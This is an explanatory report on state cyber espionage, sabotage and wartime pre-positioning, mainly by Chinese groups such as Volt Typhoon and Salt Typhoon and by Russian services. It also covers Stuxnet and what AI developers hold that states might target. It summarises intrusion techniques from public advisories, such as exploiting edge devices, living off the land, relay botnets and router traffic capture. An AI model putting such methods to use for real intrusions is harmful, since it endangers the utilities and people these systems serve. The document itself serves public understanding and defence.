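# State cyber espionage and sabotage against Western infrastructure and AI systems

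## What separates cyber espionage, sabotage and preparation for war?

Governments have spied on one another through computer networks since at least the 1980s, and for most of that time they wanted information. Cyber espionage means breaking into a computer system to copy information from it. Cyber sabotage means using access to a system to damage, disable or corrupt it or something it controls, such as a power grid or a hospital's records. Pre-positioning falls between the two. It means gaining access to a system in peacetime and keeping that access so that the intruder can disrupt the system later, perhaps in a war, although the disruption may never happen.

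Western agencies attribute most state activity against Western networks to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) judged in its annual threat assessment that all four are able to "pre-position or execute" disruptive and destructive attacks on American critical infrastructure (power, water, transport and communications). This judgment concerns their ability to attack rather than attacks they have carried out. The four governments routinely deny such accusations.

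A government's options for responding depend heavily on which of the three activities it believes it has found. No treaty bans peacetime espionage as such, and nearly every state that can practise it does. Sabotage that wrecks a power station may count as a use of force under the United Nations Charter, depending on the harm. Preparation for war, or pre-positioning, fits neither case well because it has not yet caused any damage.

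### One foothold, three purposes

Alder Valley Water is an invented company that supplies 90,000 people and a naval base. Its staff use an office network for email, billing and engineering drawings. A second network runs the pumps and the chlorine dosing. An intruder gets in through a remote-access device that nobody had updated and finds an administrator's password. The intruder now has a foothold, a point of access inside the victim's network that they can return to.

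Up to this point, nobody could tell from the technical traces what the intruder came for. Copying the customer records and leaving would be espionage, while stopping the pumps would be sabotage. If the intruder takes a fresh set of passwords every few months, studies the network map and otherwise does nothing, that fits pre-positioning, although the utility's defenders see only an intruder who did very little. The engineering drawings are even harder to interpret, because a spy interested in the naval base and a planner of sabotage would both copy them.

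In *Espionage or War Preparation?*, Burton (2026) studied how investigators inferred intent in recent cases. She similarly concluded that identical access served different purposes, and that the choice of victims was the strongest evidence of which purpose it served. Her study is an analysis of documents, so it is better evidence of how agencies reason than of whether they are right. The reasoning is sensible, since a small waterworks holds few secrets and a foreign service that returns to it for years probably wants something other than its files. The naval base somewhat weakens this inference, because water consumption can reveal when ships are in port. Investigators can use the choice of victims to narrow the possible purposes, but can seldom determine the purpose from that alone.

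### The course of an intrusion

One of the fuller public descriptions of such a break-in is *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US cyber-defence agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI. It concerns Volt Typhoon, a group that the agencies link to the Chinese state and accuse of pre-positioning. Most of the steps it describes would be equally useful for espionage.

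The hackers begin by learning how the organisation has built its network and who administers it. They then typically enter through a device at the network's edge, such as a router, a firewall or the appliance through which employees connect from home. Some intruders use a zero-day, a flaw for which the manufacturer has no fix yet, but often they do not need one. *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an NSA, CISA and FBI report on a different set of Chinese intrusions, says that the hackers had considerable success with publicly known flaws and that investigators had seen no zero-days. Other groups send an employee a convincing email to obtain a password.

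Next, the intruder looks for an administrator's account, and sometimes finds its password badly stored on the device they broke in through. With an administrator's rights, they can copy the central directory of a Windows network, which holds the user names and scrambled passwords of everyone in the organisation, and unscramble the passwords on their own machines. They then log in as staff and move between computers using the same remote-access functions as the organisation's technicians.

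Security specialists call it "living off the land" when an intruder uses a network's own administrative tools and valid accounts instead of malware. Ordinary antivirus software searches for malicious files, and this kind of intrusion may not involve any. Defenders therefore have to look for unusual behaviour, such as an account suddenly reading logs it has never read before, and a careful intruder limits such behaviour. CISA, the NSA and the FBI suspect that Volt Typhoon in some cases avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so as not to trigger an alert.

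A spy may need only the office network, where the documents are. A saboteur who wants a physical effect usually has to go on to the operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes such as pumps, turbines and refrigeration. The lowest-level computers in an OT network are programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that each run one piece of equipment. A PLC at Alder Valley might read the level in a tank and start a pump when the level falls. Engineers advise keeping the office and plant networks separate, but connections tend to accumulate because a manager wants production figures on a screen or a supplier needs to service a pump remotely. An intruder with the right stolen account can use the same connections. Some PLCs and control stations still have the manufacturer's default password.

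The intruder also has to hide where the traffic comes from throughout, often with a botnet, a set of hijacked devices that are often home routers. *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published with agencies from nine other countries, explains that the hacker's traffic usually enters at one point, passes through several hijacked devices and leaves from one that is generally in the same region as the target. At Alder Valley, the intruder's traffic could appear to come from a nearby home. The centre believes that most hacking groups linked to China now work this way, and that several groups may share one botnet. Volt Typhoon used such a network for pre-positioning and another group, Flax Typhoon, used one for espionage, so investigators can infer little about an intruder's purpose from the use of a botnet.

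### Damage to data and damage to machines

Sabotage can halt a company for weeks without touching any industrial equipment. An attacker can do this by infecting an office network with a wiper, which is malware that destroys data so that machines stop working. Physical damage is rarer and takes more preparation, because the attacker must understand the industrial process as well as the computer, including which valve matters, how fast a rotor can safely turn and what the operators will notice.

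The best-known early case is Stuxnet, which a Belarusian security company discovered in 2010. The code spread through Windows computers, partly on USB drives, so it could reach machines with no internet connection. It did no harm to most of the computers it infected. It searched for particular Siemens controllers in the arrangement that Iran used at its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, changed the speed of the centrifuges there, and replayed normal readings to the operators while it did so. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Its makers must have known the plant in great detail, so somebody had spied on Natanz before the sabotage. Researchers widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, and David Sanger of the *New York Times* reported the same in 2012, citing unnamed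 officials, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. Western states and their partners use these methods too, and the U.S. Intelligence Community notes that Iran struggled to defend itself against Israeli cyber attacks during the twelve-day war of 2025.

### The services and their contractors

China's two most important institutions for cyber operations are the Ministry of State Security, its civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army. Private companies do part of the work for both. The 2025 advisory by NSA, CISA and FBI links the intrusions it describes to at least three of these companies (Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie) and states that they supply the ministry and several army units. According to NCSC, another firm, Integrity Technology Group, ran a botnet that infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024.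 Help Net Security's *Compromised everyday devices power Chinese cyber espionage operations* (2026) reports that the Council of the European Union later sanctioned the company over attacks that compromised more than 65,000 devices in six member states. Contractors make it harder to establish who ordered an operation, because a company can serve several customers and evidence that identifies the company does not necessarily identify the customer.

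Russia has three services with their own hackers. According to the UK government's *Russia's FSB malign activity* (2023), the FSB is the domestic security service and successor to the Soviet KGB, the SVR collects foreign intelligence, and the GRU is the military's intelligence arm. The FSB also operates abroad, where its Centre 16 has for years broken into energy, aviation and government networks. Some of this activity is hard to classify even in hindsight. In 2020 the centre scanned and probed American aviation networks for months, and the British government says only that the centre could use the results to gain access later.

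The GRU divides its work more visibly among its units. The UK government's *Profile* (2025), a paper on the service, describes Unit 26165 as a skilled collector of intelligence that also leaks what it steals, and Unit 74455 as a specialist in destruction whose main targets include infrastructure and industrial control systems. A newer unit, 29155, put a wiper on more than 70 Ukrainian government systems shortly before the invasion of 2022. But the unit involved does not always reveal an operation's purpose. The same paper lists the 2015 sabotage of the French broadcaster TV5 Monde under Unit 26165, the intelligence collectors, and records that Unit 29155 copied data from two Estonian ministries in 2020.

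Iran's main actor is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, though the country's intelligence ministry also has hackers. The U.S. Intelligence Community rates Iran's hackers below the Chinese and Russian services and notes that their successes have come against poorly defended targets. North Korea's hackers belong largely to the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's foreign intelligence agency, and they also seek money, which the other countries' hackers mostly do not. According to the same U.S. assessment, cryptocurrency theft and other financial crime bring in at least $1 billion a year for North Korea's weapons programmes. North Korea also gets its people hired abroad as IT workers under false identities, which gives them access to their employers' systems without having to break in.

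### Why one group has several names

Security companies usually discover a group before anyone knows who its members are. Each company collects the traces that seem to belong together, such as shared tools, servers and habits, and gives the collection a name. Because companies have different customers, they see different traces, and their collections overlap without matching exactly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026), which introduced a new set of names, says that exact comparisons between companies' groups are rarely possible.

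Many of the names given to hacking groups indicate their country of origin. Microsoft (2023) adopted weather terms: Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia, Sandstorm for Iran and Sleet for North Korea. The security company CrowdStrike uses animals, with Panda for China and Bear for Russia, while Google now uses Castle for China and Relic for Russia. Microsoft's *Announcing a new strategic collaboration to bring clarity to threat actor naming* describes a joint list with CrowdStrike that translates between their naming systems but does not replace them. The GRU's Unit 74455 is usually called Sandworm, but SecurityWeek lists thirteen other names besides APT44 and Google's new label, Sandworm Relic.

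| Common name | State and service | Some other names | Known chiefly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volt Typhoon | China | Vanguard Panda, Bronze Silhouette, Insidious Taurus | Pre-positioning in infrastructure |
| Salt Typhoon | China, with contractors | Operator Panda, RedMike, GhostEmperor | Espionage through telephone and internet companies |
| Sandworm | Russia, GRU Unit 74455 | APT44, Seashell Blizzard, Voodoo Bear | Destructive attacks |
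| Fancy Bear | Russia, GRU Unit 26165 | APT28, Strontium, Lake Relic | Espionage and leaks |
| Cozy Bear | Russia, SVR | APT29, Midnight Blizzard, Ice Relic | Espionage |

The names given to hacking groups can mislead. *Call Them What They Are*, a Just Security commentary that asks for one public naming standard, complains that Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon sound alike, although Salt Typhoon collects intelligence from telephone companies and Volt Typhoon threatens to disrupt infrastructure. The commentary also blames marketing, since a memorable name advertises the firm that coined it. The criticism has some merit, but even under a single standard, investigators with different evidence could still disagree about where one group ends and the next begins. In their 2025 advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI declined to adopt any company's name and warned that the commercial groupings may not correspond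 one to one with their own.

### What an AI developer holds

A company that builds advanced AI models has office networks and weak passwords like any other company, but it also has several things that a state might want more than a waterworks' drawings. The first is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

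The code that trains and runs the model is smaller still. Research may be worth more than either over time, because a list of failed experiments can save a competitor months. Much of that research is in documents, chat messages and employees' heads. User data is a more traditional target for spies. People and companies give AI systems their contracts, source code and private worries, so an intelligence service that could read the conversations would learn about many organisations through one break-in.

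The last asset is the computing capacity in data centres full of advanced chips, which the U.S. Intelligence Community describes as the foundation of the most advanced AI research. It also judges that China aims to displace the United States as the leader in AI by 2030. A thief could try to use the chips remotely to run a stolen model. A saboteur would rather shut them down, or secretly corrupt a model during training so that its owner keeps trusting it. Data centres are also industrial sites that depend on pumps and refrigeration run by much the same kind of controllers as those at Alder Valley.

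## Has China prepared to disrupt Western infrastructure in a war?

American agencies believe with high confidence that it has. It is well established that hackers whom Western governments link to the Chinese state broke into American power, water, transport and communications companies, kept their access for years and took an interest in industrial equipment. The agencies infer that the hackers did this to prepare for a war. Investigators have not published an order or plan to attack a Western target, or reported a case in which the hackers used this access to disrupt anything.

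### What the agencies found

Microsoft and the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand first publicly described Volt Typhoon on the same day in May 2023. According to TRT World's *US, allies, Microsoft allege attacks by China-backed cyber actor*, Microsoft said the group had been active since mid-2021 and had targeted Guam, an American island in the western Pacific with important military bases. Microsoft judged with moderate confidence that the hackers were developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

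In a February 2024 advisory, CISA, NSA and FBI confirmed that the group had broken into the office networks of multiple organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the US mainland and in US territories including Guam. They saw signs that the hackers had been in some of these networks for at least five years. They also judged with high confidence that the group wanted to move from the office networks into OT and disrupt it. "High confidence" means that the agencies thought strong evidence supported this judgment, but they had not confirmed it as they had the break-ins.

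The public case is mostly about the United States, and the allied agencies that signed the advisory were more reserved about their own countries. Canada's agency thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than the threat to American infrastructure, although a disruption there could spread across the border. The Australian and New Zealand agencies judged only that their countries' infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity.

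One victim was a real water utility similar to Alder Valley. The hackers logged in with an administrator's account and over nine months reached a file server, the central directory and a server that manages virtual machines, which sat next to the industrial equipment. On that last server they listed a remote-login program's saved connections, which included water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The agencies concluded that the hackers potentially had access to all of these, but did not report that the hackers had opened any of the connections. In a different break-in, the hackers reached a control system and were in a position to move to a second one.

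The hackers were also patient. At one victim, they targeted a network administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the browser's saved passwords and the key needed to decrypt them. At another, they probably copied the password directory from three central servers over four years.

The hackers used the KV botnet to hide their origin. It included old Cisco and Netgear routers that the manufacturers no longer supported. Mandiant's *Volt Typhoon Brief* notes that other Chinese groups also used the botnet. The FBI disrupted it in December 2023.

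### A small utility in Massachusetts

The Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, a public utility that serves the towns of Littleton and Boxborough, is one of the few victims whose name is public. According to CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network*, the hackers had been in its network since February 2023. They got in through a firewall flaw that was about a year old, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. In August the utility installed sensors from Dragos, a company that protects industrial networks, but Dragos's threat hunters were not yet fully involved. The FBI warned the utility in November, just before Thanksgiving. Press reports say the hackers had access for more than 300 days, which is slightly longer than the time between February and the warning, so either they remained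 for a while afterwards or the figure was rounded up.

Once called in, Dragos found traces of the hackers moving between computers close to the utility's OT. They had collected data about the OT systems but had not stolen any sensitive customer data. MITRE credits the separation between the office and plant networks with keeping the hackers out of the plant. That separation was presumably imperfect, because Dragos lists mixed office and plant traffic among the utility's earlier problems.

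Dragos wrote its account as a case study to advertise the products Littleton had bought, which is a reason to doubt the praise in it more than the basic facts. Dragos attributes the break-in to Voltzite, its name for a group that "overlaps with" Volt Typhoon.

### From access to intent

Burton's study of intent used two techniques from intelligence work and found that the choice of victims was the strongest evidence. The Diamond Model describes an intrusion in terms of its attacker, victim, tools and the infrastructure behind it. In Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation and looks for evidence against each, because a fact that fits one explanation often fits the others too. Both are useful for examining how the American agencies inferred intent from access.

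IBM's *Are attackers already embedded in U.S. critical infrastructure networks?* reports that Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, argued that break-ins at water systems and power grids have little espionage value. Some of the victims were small organisations with weak security that served larger ones or important locations. The group researched its victims beforehand and returned to the same ones for years, which takes effort and suggests that it wanted those victims in particular. The initial break-in at Littleton may be weaker evidence of the group's purpose, because hackers who search the internet for a known firewall flaw will find many small utilities by accident.

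Secureworks' *Chinese Cyberespionage Group BRONZE SILHOUETTE Targets US Government and Defense Organizations* describes the same group breaking into government and defence organisations since 2021, and concludes that it was gathering intelligence. The victims that called in Secureworks were different from those the agencies visited, so both could be right about what they saw.

The hackers were also interested in operational technology (OT), the systems that control physical equipment. At one victim they took diagrams and documents about control systems, relays and switchgear, and elsewhere they tried manufacturers' default passwords on industrial equipment. A spy might want the drawings to copy American technology, but testing passwords on a control system is harder to explain as spying.

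The agencies also point out that the hackers took little data. Security companies reported that the group usually went quiet after stealing passwords, and the agencies observed the same pattern. This is probably the weakest part of the argument as people usually state it, because the hackers did take files in several cases. They mostly took passwords and information about the plant and network, which is stronger evidence than the small amount of data taken. They also deleted logs selectively, so investigators may have missed some thefts.

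Finally, some of the victims are near military bases and communications routes that the United States would need in a war in Asia, most clearly those in Guam. Others do not fit this pattern. *Chinese hackers are positioning to strike U.S. critical infrastructure* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Dragos had also seen Voltzite target African electricity companies and break into the emergency services network of a large American city, apparently to steal geographical information.

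Each of the four parts of the argument has an innocent, or at least less alarming, explanation. Together the parts are fairly persuasive, because a sceptic needs a separate explanation for each. But they come largely from the same investigations, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

An analysis of public documents like Burton's cannot settle the matter, because the agencies may have evidence from intercepted messages or human sources that they would never publish and that could make their case much stronger. Readers also cannot tell whether the agencies left out victims that looked more like targets for ordinary spying. Official documents tend to repeat one another, so a judgment that appears in ten of them may rest on one investigation.

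### Spying, an open option or a warning?

The method of competing hypotheses can at least narrow down the possible explanations. The main ones are ordinary espionage, a general option for disruption that China keeps for any crisis, preparation for a war over Taiwan, and a warning meant to keep the United States out of such a war.

| Evidence | Ordinary espionage | General option | War over Taiwan | Warning |
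|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of access to small utilities | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits well | Fits well |
| Attempts to log in to industrial equipment | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits well | Fits partly |
| Government and defence victims | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits partly |
| Victims on Guam | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits well | Fits well |
| African electricity companies | Fits well | Fits partly | Fits badly | Fits badly |
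| Efforts to stay hidden | Fits well | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly |

Espionage explains much of the campaign, and in 2023 it could reasonably explain all of it. Huntress' *Calm In The Storm* judged that the activity seen until then was probably limited to gaining access and gathering information. Espionage has been much harder to defend as the only explanation since the agencies published what they had found inside the utilities. A group can spy and prepare for disruption at the same time.

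The published evidence does little to show whether China is preparing for a war over Taiwan or wants a general option to disrupt infrastructure. Military planners like to have options long before anyone decides to use them, and the American agencies wrote of attacks "in the event of a major crisis or conflict". Recorded Future (2022), a threat-intelligence company, judged that China's aims in a cyber war almost certainly include disrupting critical infrastructure and weakening the Taiwanese leadership's will to fight. The access would therefore be useful to China in a war over Taiwan, but this does not show that Chinese leaders have decided on one. Uncertainty about an intruder's intent could matter a great deal in a crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a scholarly article on the United States and China, describes how a government that discovers an intruder might respond with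 force because it would struggle to tell espionage from preparation for an attack.

The Volt Typhoon campaign is unlikely to have begun as a warning, because a warning works only if the other side knows about it, and the hackers went to great lengths to stay hidden. China could, however, have started to use it as one after the Americans found it. The main evidence for this later use is an April 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report about a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the report, in which unnamed sources said that a Chinese delegation linked years of intrusions at American ports, water utilities and airports to growing American support for Taiwan. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but a former American official said that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and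 a warning.

This evidence is interesting but should not carry much weight by itself. Anonymous sources later told a reporter what Americans thought a Chinese official meant. Even a plain admission would not show whether the official was explaining why China had begun the campaign or making use of it after the fact. Burton similarly found that stated motives needed corroboration. According to a headline in the state-run *Global Times* that a reader posted under Schneier's article, China's foreign ministry rejected the report as a "distortion of facts".

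China publicly maintains that Volt Typhoon is an international ransomware gang. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. None of the agencies' or companies' accounts of Volt Typhoon mentions a ransom demand, and a gang would earn nothing by repeatedly stealing a small utility's passwords for years without using them. Some criminals sell access to others, but they have little reason to wait five years for a buyer. Chinese suspicion of American motives is easier to understand. OODA Loop's *China Uses Alleged Leaked Intel Docs to Flip Narrative of Volt Typhoon* concedes that American calls for more spending against the group echo Beijing's complaint that Washington uses China as a pretext.

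### Rehearsals for an attack

Most evidence about Chinese intentions comes from the victims' side. But *Leaked technical documents show China rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbors' critical infrastructure*, published in February 2026 by Recorded Future's news service, The Record, describes leaked source code, training material and work reports for a system called Expedition Cloud. Hackers can use the system to practise against copies of real foreign networks. The networks to be copied include those of power, energy transmission and transport companies.

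In an exercise, a reconnaissance group maps the copied network and looks for ways in, and an attack group then chooses a route and carries out the operation. The system records everything both groups do so that analysts can replay the exercise and compare attempts. The documents give no role to defenders, who usually take part in ordinary training exercises. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, said hackers could map a real network, practise on a copy and come back later already knowing their way around. The plant diagrams and network maps that Volt Typhoon collected would be what someone needs to build such a copy, but nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon is connected to this system.

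The files became public by accident. Malware infected the computer of one of the system's developers, and copies of his files ended up on an unprotected server, along with his family's personal documents. The blog NetAskari first reported on them. Independent experts whom The Record consulted were highly confident that the files were authentic, because of the amount, complexity and variety of the technical material. Their assessment is good evidence of authenticity, but not confirmation. Neither CyberPeace, the Chinese company that built the system, nor the Chinese embassy in London answered questions.

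The documents do not identify the customer. The experts saw no plausible alternative to the Chinese state, but they could not tell whether the army, one of the security ministries or several of these bodies had bought the system. The targets named in the documents are China's "main operational opponents in the South China Sea and Indochina directions", and there is nothing direct about plans against the United States or Europe. The documents are good evidence that a Chinese state body wanted to rehearse attacks on foreign infrastructure, and they count against the foreign ministry's general statement that Beijing opposes hacking. Cary estimated that fewer than seven countries have built this capability into their operations, which implies that China is not the only one.

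### What investigators reported in 2026

Official publications in 2026 added little about the purpose of China's intrusions. The U.S. Intelligence Community's March assessment described what China is able to do, and a commentary in The National Interest (2026) criticized it for hedging on specific operations already under way. An international advisory in April covered the botnets used by Volt Typhoon and other groups. CISA still publishes the 2024 judgment and extends part of it to Salt Typhoon, a group better known for spying on telephone companies. Most of the new evidence came from private firms.

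In February, Dragos (2026) reported that Voltzite had entered the operations of American oil and gas pipelines through modems that connect remote equipment over the mobile network. The hackers then moved to the computers that engineers use to program the equipment, where they copied configuration files and alarm data and investigated what would make the process shut down. Dragos therefore moved the group from Stage 1 of a standard model of industrial attacks, which covers breaking in and collecting information, to Stage 2, which covers developing and carrying out an attack on the equipment itself.

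This may be the most direct public evidence of an interest in disruption, since an ordinary spy has little use for knowing what stops a pipeline. A less threatening explanation is that an intruder who wants to stay hidden also has to know what would set off an alarm. Dragos announced the finding in a press release that promotes its products and names no victims, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

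Dragos also described a second group, Sylvanite, that breaks into networks quickly and hands its access to Voltzite. Dragos found Sylvanite while working at American electricity and water utilities. A third group, Azurite, steals network diagrams and alarm data from industrial companies in the United States, Europe, Australia and Asia. Azurite overlaps with Flax Typhoon, a group that has broken into networks in Taiwan. EuRepoC's *Advanced Persistent Threat Profile VoltFlax Typhoon* (2024) points out that Microsoft had interpreted those break-ins much less alarmingly than Volt Typhoon's. If Dragos is right about the overlap, China's spies and its possible saboteurs are less distinct than their reputations suggest, and European companies have more reason to worry than the 2024 advisory implied.

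In October, Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecommunications company Lumen, described how Volt Typhoon had hidden its most sensitive work since about the time the FBI disrupted the KV botnet. According to Help Net Security's *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (2026), the group built a new chain of hijacked devices for each session instead of maintaining a permanent botnet. It typically used a home router once and then restored it to its original state. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that a chain could have up to six links.

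The hackers used this network, which Lumen calls Silent Train, to attack the central systems that companies use to manage many devices. An attacker who controls one of these systems can skip much of the slow movement from computer to computer that the agencies described in 2024. Lumen counted at least four zero-days in these attacks. Cisco's researchers found custom malware on some Cisco network controllers and tied it to a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train. Using custom malware is a departure from Volt Typhoon's habit of living off the land.

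Lumen's list of victims could point to either planned disruption or espionage. The Vanguard USA's *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train network* (2026), which draws on trade press reports, says that most targets were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, concentrated in Hawaii, California and Texas. The hundreds of victims that Lumen notified also included water, energy, transport and aviation organisations. Lumen believes that the group was positioning itself to disrupt networks connected to the Indo-Pacific. The targets' locations support this, but spies would also target defence contractors, and Help Net Security reports that the hackers also used the network to copy data out. Lumen's lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned that such a short-lived network gives only a partial view of the group's activity. Two people who asked for anonymity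 also told the trade press that hackers had targeted Energy Department facilities over the past year and that several utilities had dealt with problems related to Volt Typhoon.

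## What has state espionage taken from telephone and government networks?

Chinese hackers have copied call records from American telephone companies, the private communications of some people in politics and government, and information about court-ordered wiretaps. Russian hackers have read the email of American government departments. The American government has confirmed these thefts, but outsiders know much less about how China and Russia used the material. Officials' statements about its value in a war are mostly inference.

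### Salt Typhoon inside the telephone companies

American newspapers reported in autumn 2024 that Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the country's largest telephone and internet companies. That November, the FBI and CISA confirmed in a joint statement that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records. The hackers also accessed the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied some information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders.

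A call record shows which number called which, when and for how long, and often which cell tower the phone was using, but not what anyone said. The court orders concern wiretaps. American law requires telephone companies to build systems for tapping a customer's line when a court orders it, and anyone who breaks into such a system may see whose lines the police are tapping. A foreign intelligence service could use this to learn which of its agents the FBI had noticed. The joint statement does not include whether China learned anything like this.

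By the end of 2024, the White House counted nine American telecommunications companies among Salt Typhoon's victims. In August 2025 the FBI gave a broader count of at least 200 American organisations and about 80 countries, which was not limited to telecommunications companies. Norway's Police Security Service disclosed in February 2026 that the group had exploited vulnerable network devices in Norway, but it gave few details and little indication of what the hackers took. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) notes that Beijing denies such allegations.

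### How the hackers copied the traffic

The most detailed public account of the method is an advisory that 23 agencies from 13 countries, including NSA, CISA and the FBI, published in August 2025. It dates the activity to at least 2021 and draws on investigations in several countries through July 2025, according to CISA. Burton found that such joint judgments depended on shared knowledge, so the 23 signatures may rest on far fewer investigations. An agency's signature also does not necessarily mean that the hackers had reached telephone companies in its own country.

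The hackers concentrated on routers, especially the large ones that carry traffic across a telephone company's network. They used publicly known flaws to get in, including a Cisco flaw from 2018, and some routers accepted "cisco" as both username and password. But the agencies described how the hackers first got in as a "critical information gap", so the known flaws explain only the cases that investigators could reconstruct.

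Many routers can copy passing traffic to another connection, a function engineers use to find faults. The hackers used this function, or the router's own recording tool, to collect traffic. They recorded the traffic of particular customers of internet companies, which suggests that they often knew whom they were looking for. They also wanted passwords. In one case the advisory describes, they recorded the messages a router exchanges with a central server when an administrator logs in. In at least one case, the router stored the key to those messages in an easily reversible form, so the hackers could have decrypted the recordings on their own machines.

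With an administrator's password, a hacker can log in to many more routers. Telephone companies connect their networks directly to one another, and the hackers used these trusted links to get from one company into the next. The NSA and its partners worry that the same links carried stolen data out, because companies may place few limits on what they accept from one another. The hackers also broke into devices whose owners did not interest them in order to reach others, so the FBI's count of 200 organisations may include some that were not the intended targets.

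Getting the hackers out is difficult because they often watch a victim's mail servers and administrators' accounts for signs that somebody has noticed them. If defenders close one entrance, the hackers may hide the others. The agencies therefore advise defenders to find all of the hackers' access, if possible, and then remove it all at the same time. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that they had secured their networks, but outsiders have no good way to check this claim.

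### What the data could do in a war

According to the 2025 advisory, data from telephone companies, hotels and transport companies can let Chinese intelligence services track their targets' communications and movements around the world. No Western agency has published a case in which China used such data to follow a soldier or plan an attack. The nearest thing to observed use is ordinary spying on a large scale. The White House said in December 2024 that the hackers had gathered data on many phones around Washington, and officials believed they wanted to find out who owned the phones and which owners were worth listening to.

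Call records could have military uses, though. If several hundred phones spend every night near a naval base and then disappear from the network in the same week, a ship has probably sailed. The records could also reveal what an organisation depends on. At Alder Valley Water, the invented utility that supplies such a base, they might show which contractor the control room rings whenever a pump fails. An attacker who could not get into the utility might then attack the contractor instead.

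There is better evidence that the hackers collected material for further break-ins. The advisory lists network diagrams, equipment inventories, supplier lists and passwords among the data they may look for. According to a Department of Homeland Security memo that became public in July 2025, Salt Typhoon spent about nine months of 2024 in the network of one state's Army National Guard. It copied the network's configuration and its traffic with Guard networks in every other state and at least four territories. The memo warned that this could help the hackers break into those networks too, but it is again an inference that they did.

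Espionage remains a better explanation of Salt Typhoon's purpose than preparation for sabotage. The changes the advisory describes mostly served to copy traffic, keep access or hide, and it contains nothing like Volt Typhoon's attempts to log in to industrial equipment. Still, a hacker who can change a router's settings could also cut off or divert traffic, and CISA's description of a "deliberate and sustained campaign" to gain long-term access to critical infrastructure would also fit preparation for sabotage.

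### Russian hackers in government mailboxes

Russia's best-known theft of this kind is the SolarWinds operation, which the security company FireEye discovered in December 2020. Hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds that organisations use to manage their networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The hackers explored only a small fraction of those networks, but the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among them. The Justice Department later said that the hackers had got into email accounts at 27 federal prosecutors' offices. Russia denied involvement. The hackers could have used the same method to send a wiper, a program that destroys data, but investigators found only spying.

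Recent Russian operations look less sophisticated. According to the Czech public television news channel ČT24, the Czech cyber agency, NÚKIB, concluded in a November 2026 analysis of them that Russian state hackers mainly spy on government bodies, non-governmental organisations, companies and individuals. The agency could not rule out attempts at destructive attacks.

The hackers still get in mainly through phishing, tricking people with false messages. In one case they emailed foreign diplomatic missions while posing as a Czech ambassador's assistant, using the domain mav.cz, which is one letter different from the foreign ministry's real one. They also pose as technical support on Signal and WhatsApp, and can get past multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. This somewhat complicates CISA's advice that senior American officials use encrypted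 messaging apps, which it gave after the Salt Typhoon break-ins. Encryption prevents an intruder in a telephone company's network from reading a message, but does not protect someone who gives a stranger access to their account.

The Czech agency also describes attacks on email programs that need no such mistake, because the malicious code runs as soon as a message arrives or the recipient views it. Russian hackers also search the whole internet for badly protected routers and cameras, whoever owns them, and use them in other attacks. In 2026 the group APT28, or Fancy Bear, took over TP-Link routers in the Czech Republic through a flaw and unchanged default passwords. It then intercepted passwords and login tokens, including some for company email. A website gives a browser a login token to show that the user has already signed in, so a thief who has one may not need the password.

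The Czech findings fit American warnings from the same year. In July 2026, the NSA and its partners warned of a Russian state-supported phishing campaign against users of the Zimbra email system. In a separate advisory that month, the NSA urged better protection of routers against Russian state hackers. China also spies on governments directly. In December 2026, American officials told the *New York Times* they suspected China-linked hackers of breaching several US agencies.

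### Storing data to decrypt it later

Much of the traffic that passes through a router is encrypted, so someone who copies it cannot read it. An intelligence service may store it anyway, hoping to decrypt it with a future computer. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The main worry is that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve the mathematical problems that protect most internet connections today, although nobody is known to have built one yet.

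In *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2023), NSA, CISA and the standards institute NIST warned that hackers could target sensitive data now and decrypt it later with quantum computers. In a statement on 2 December 2026, quoted in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*, NSA said that adversaries were already gathering encrypted data to read once they had the means. The quoted sentence names no country and gives no example. CBS News adds that intelligence agencies in the United States and elsewhere follow the same strategy.

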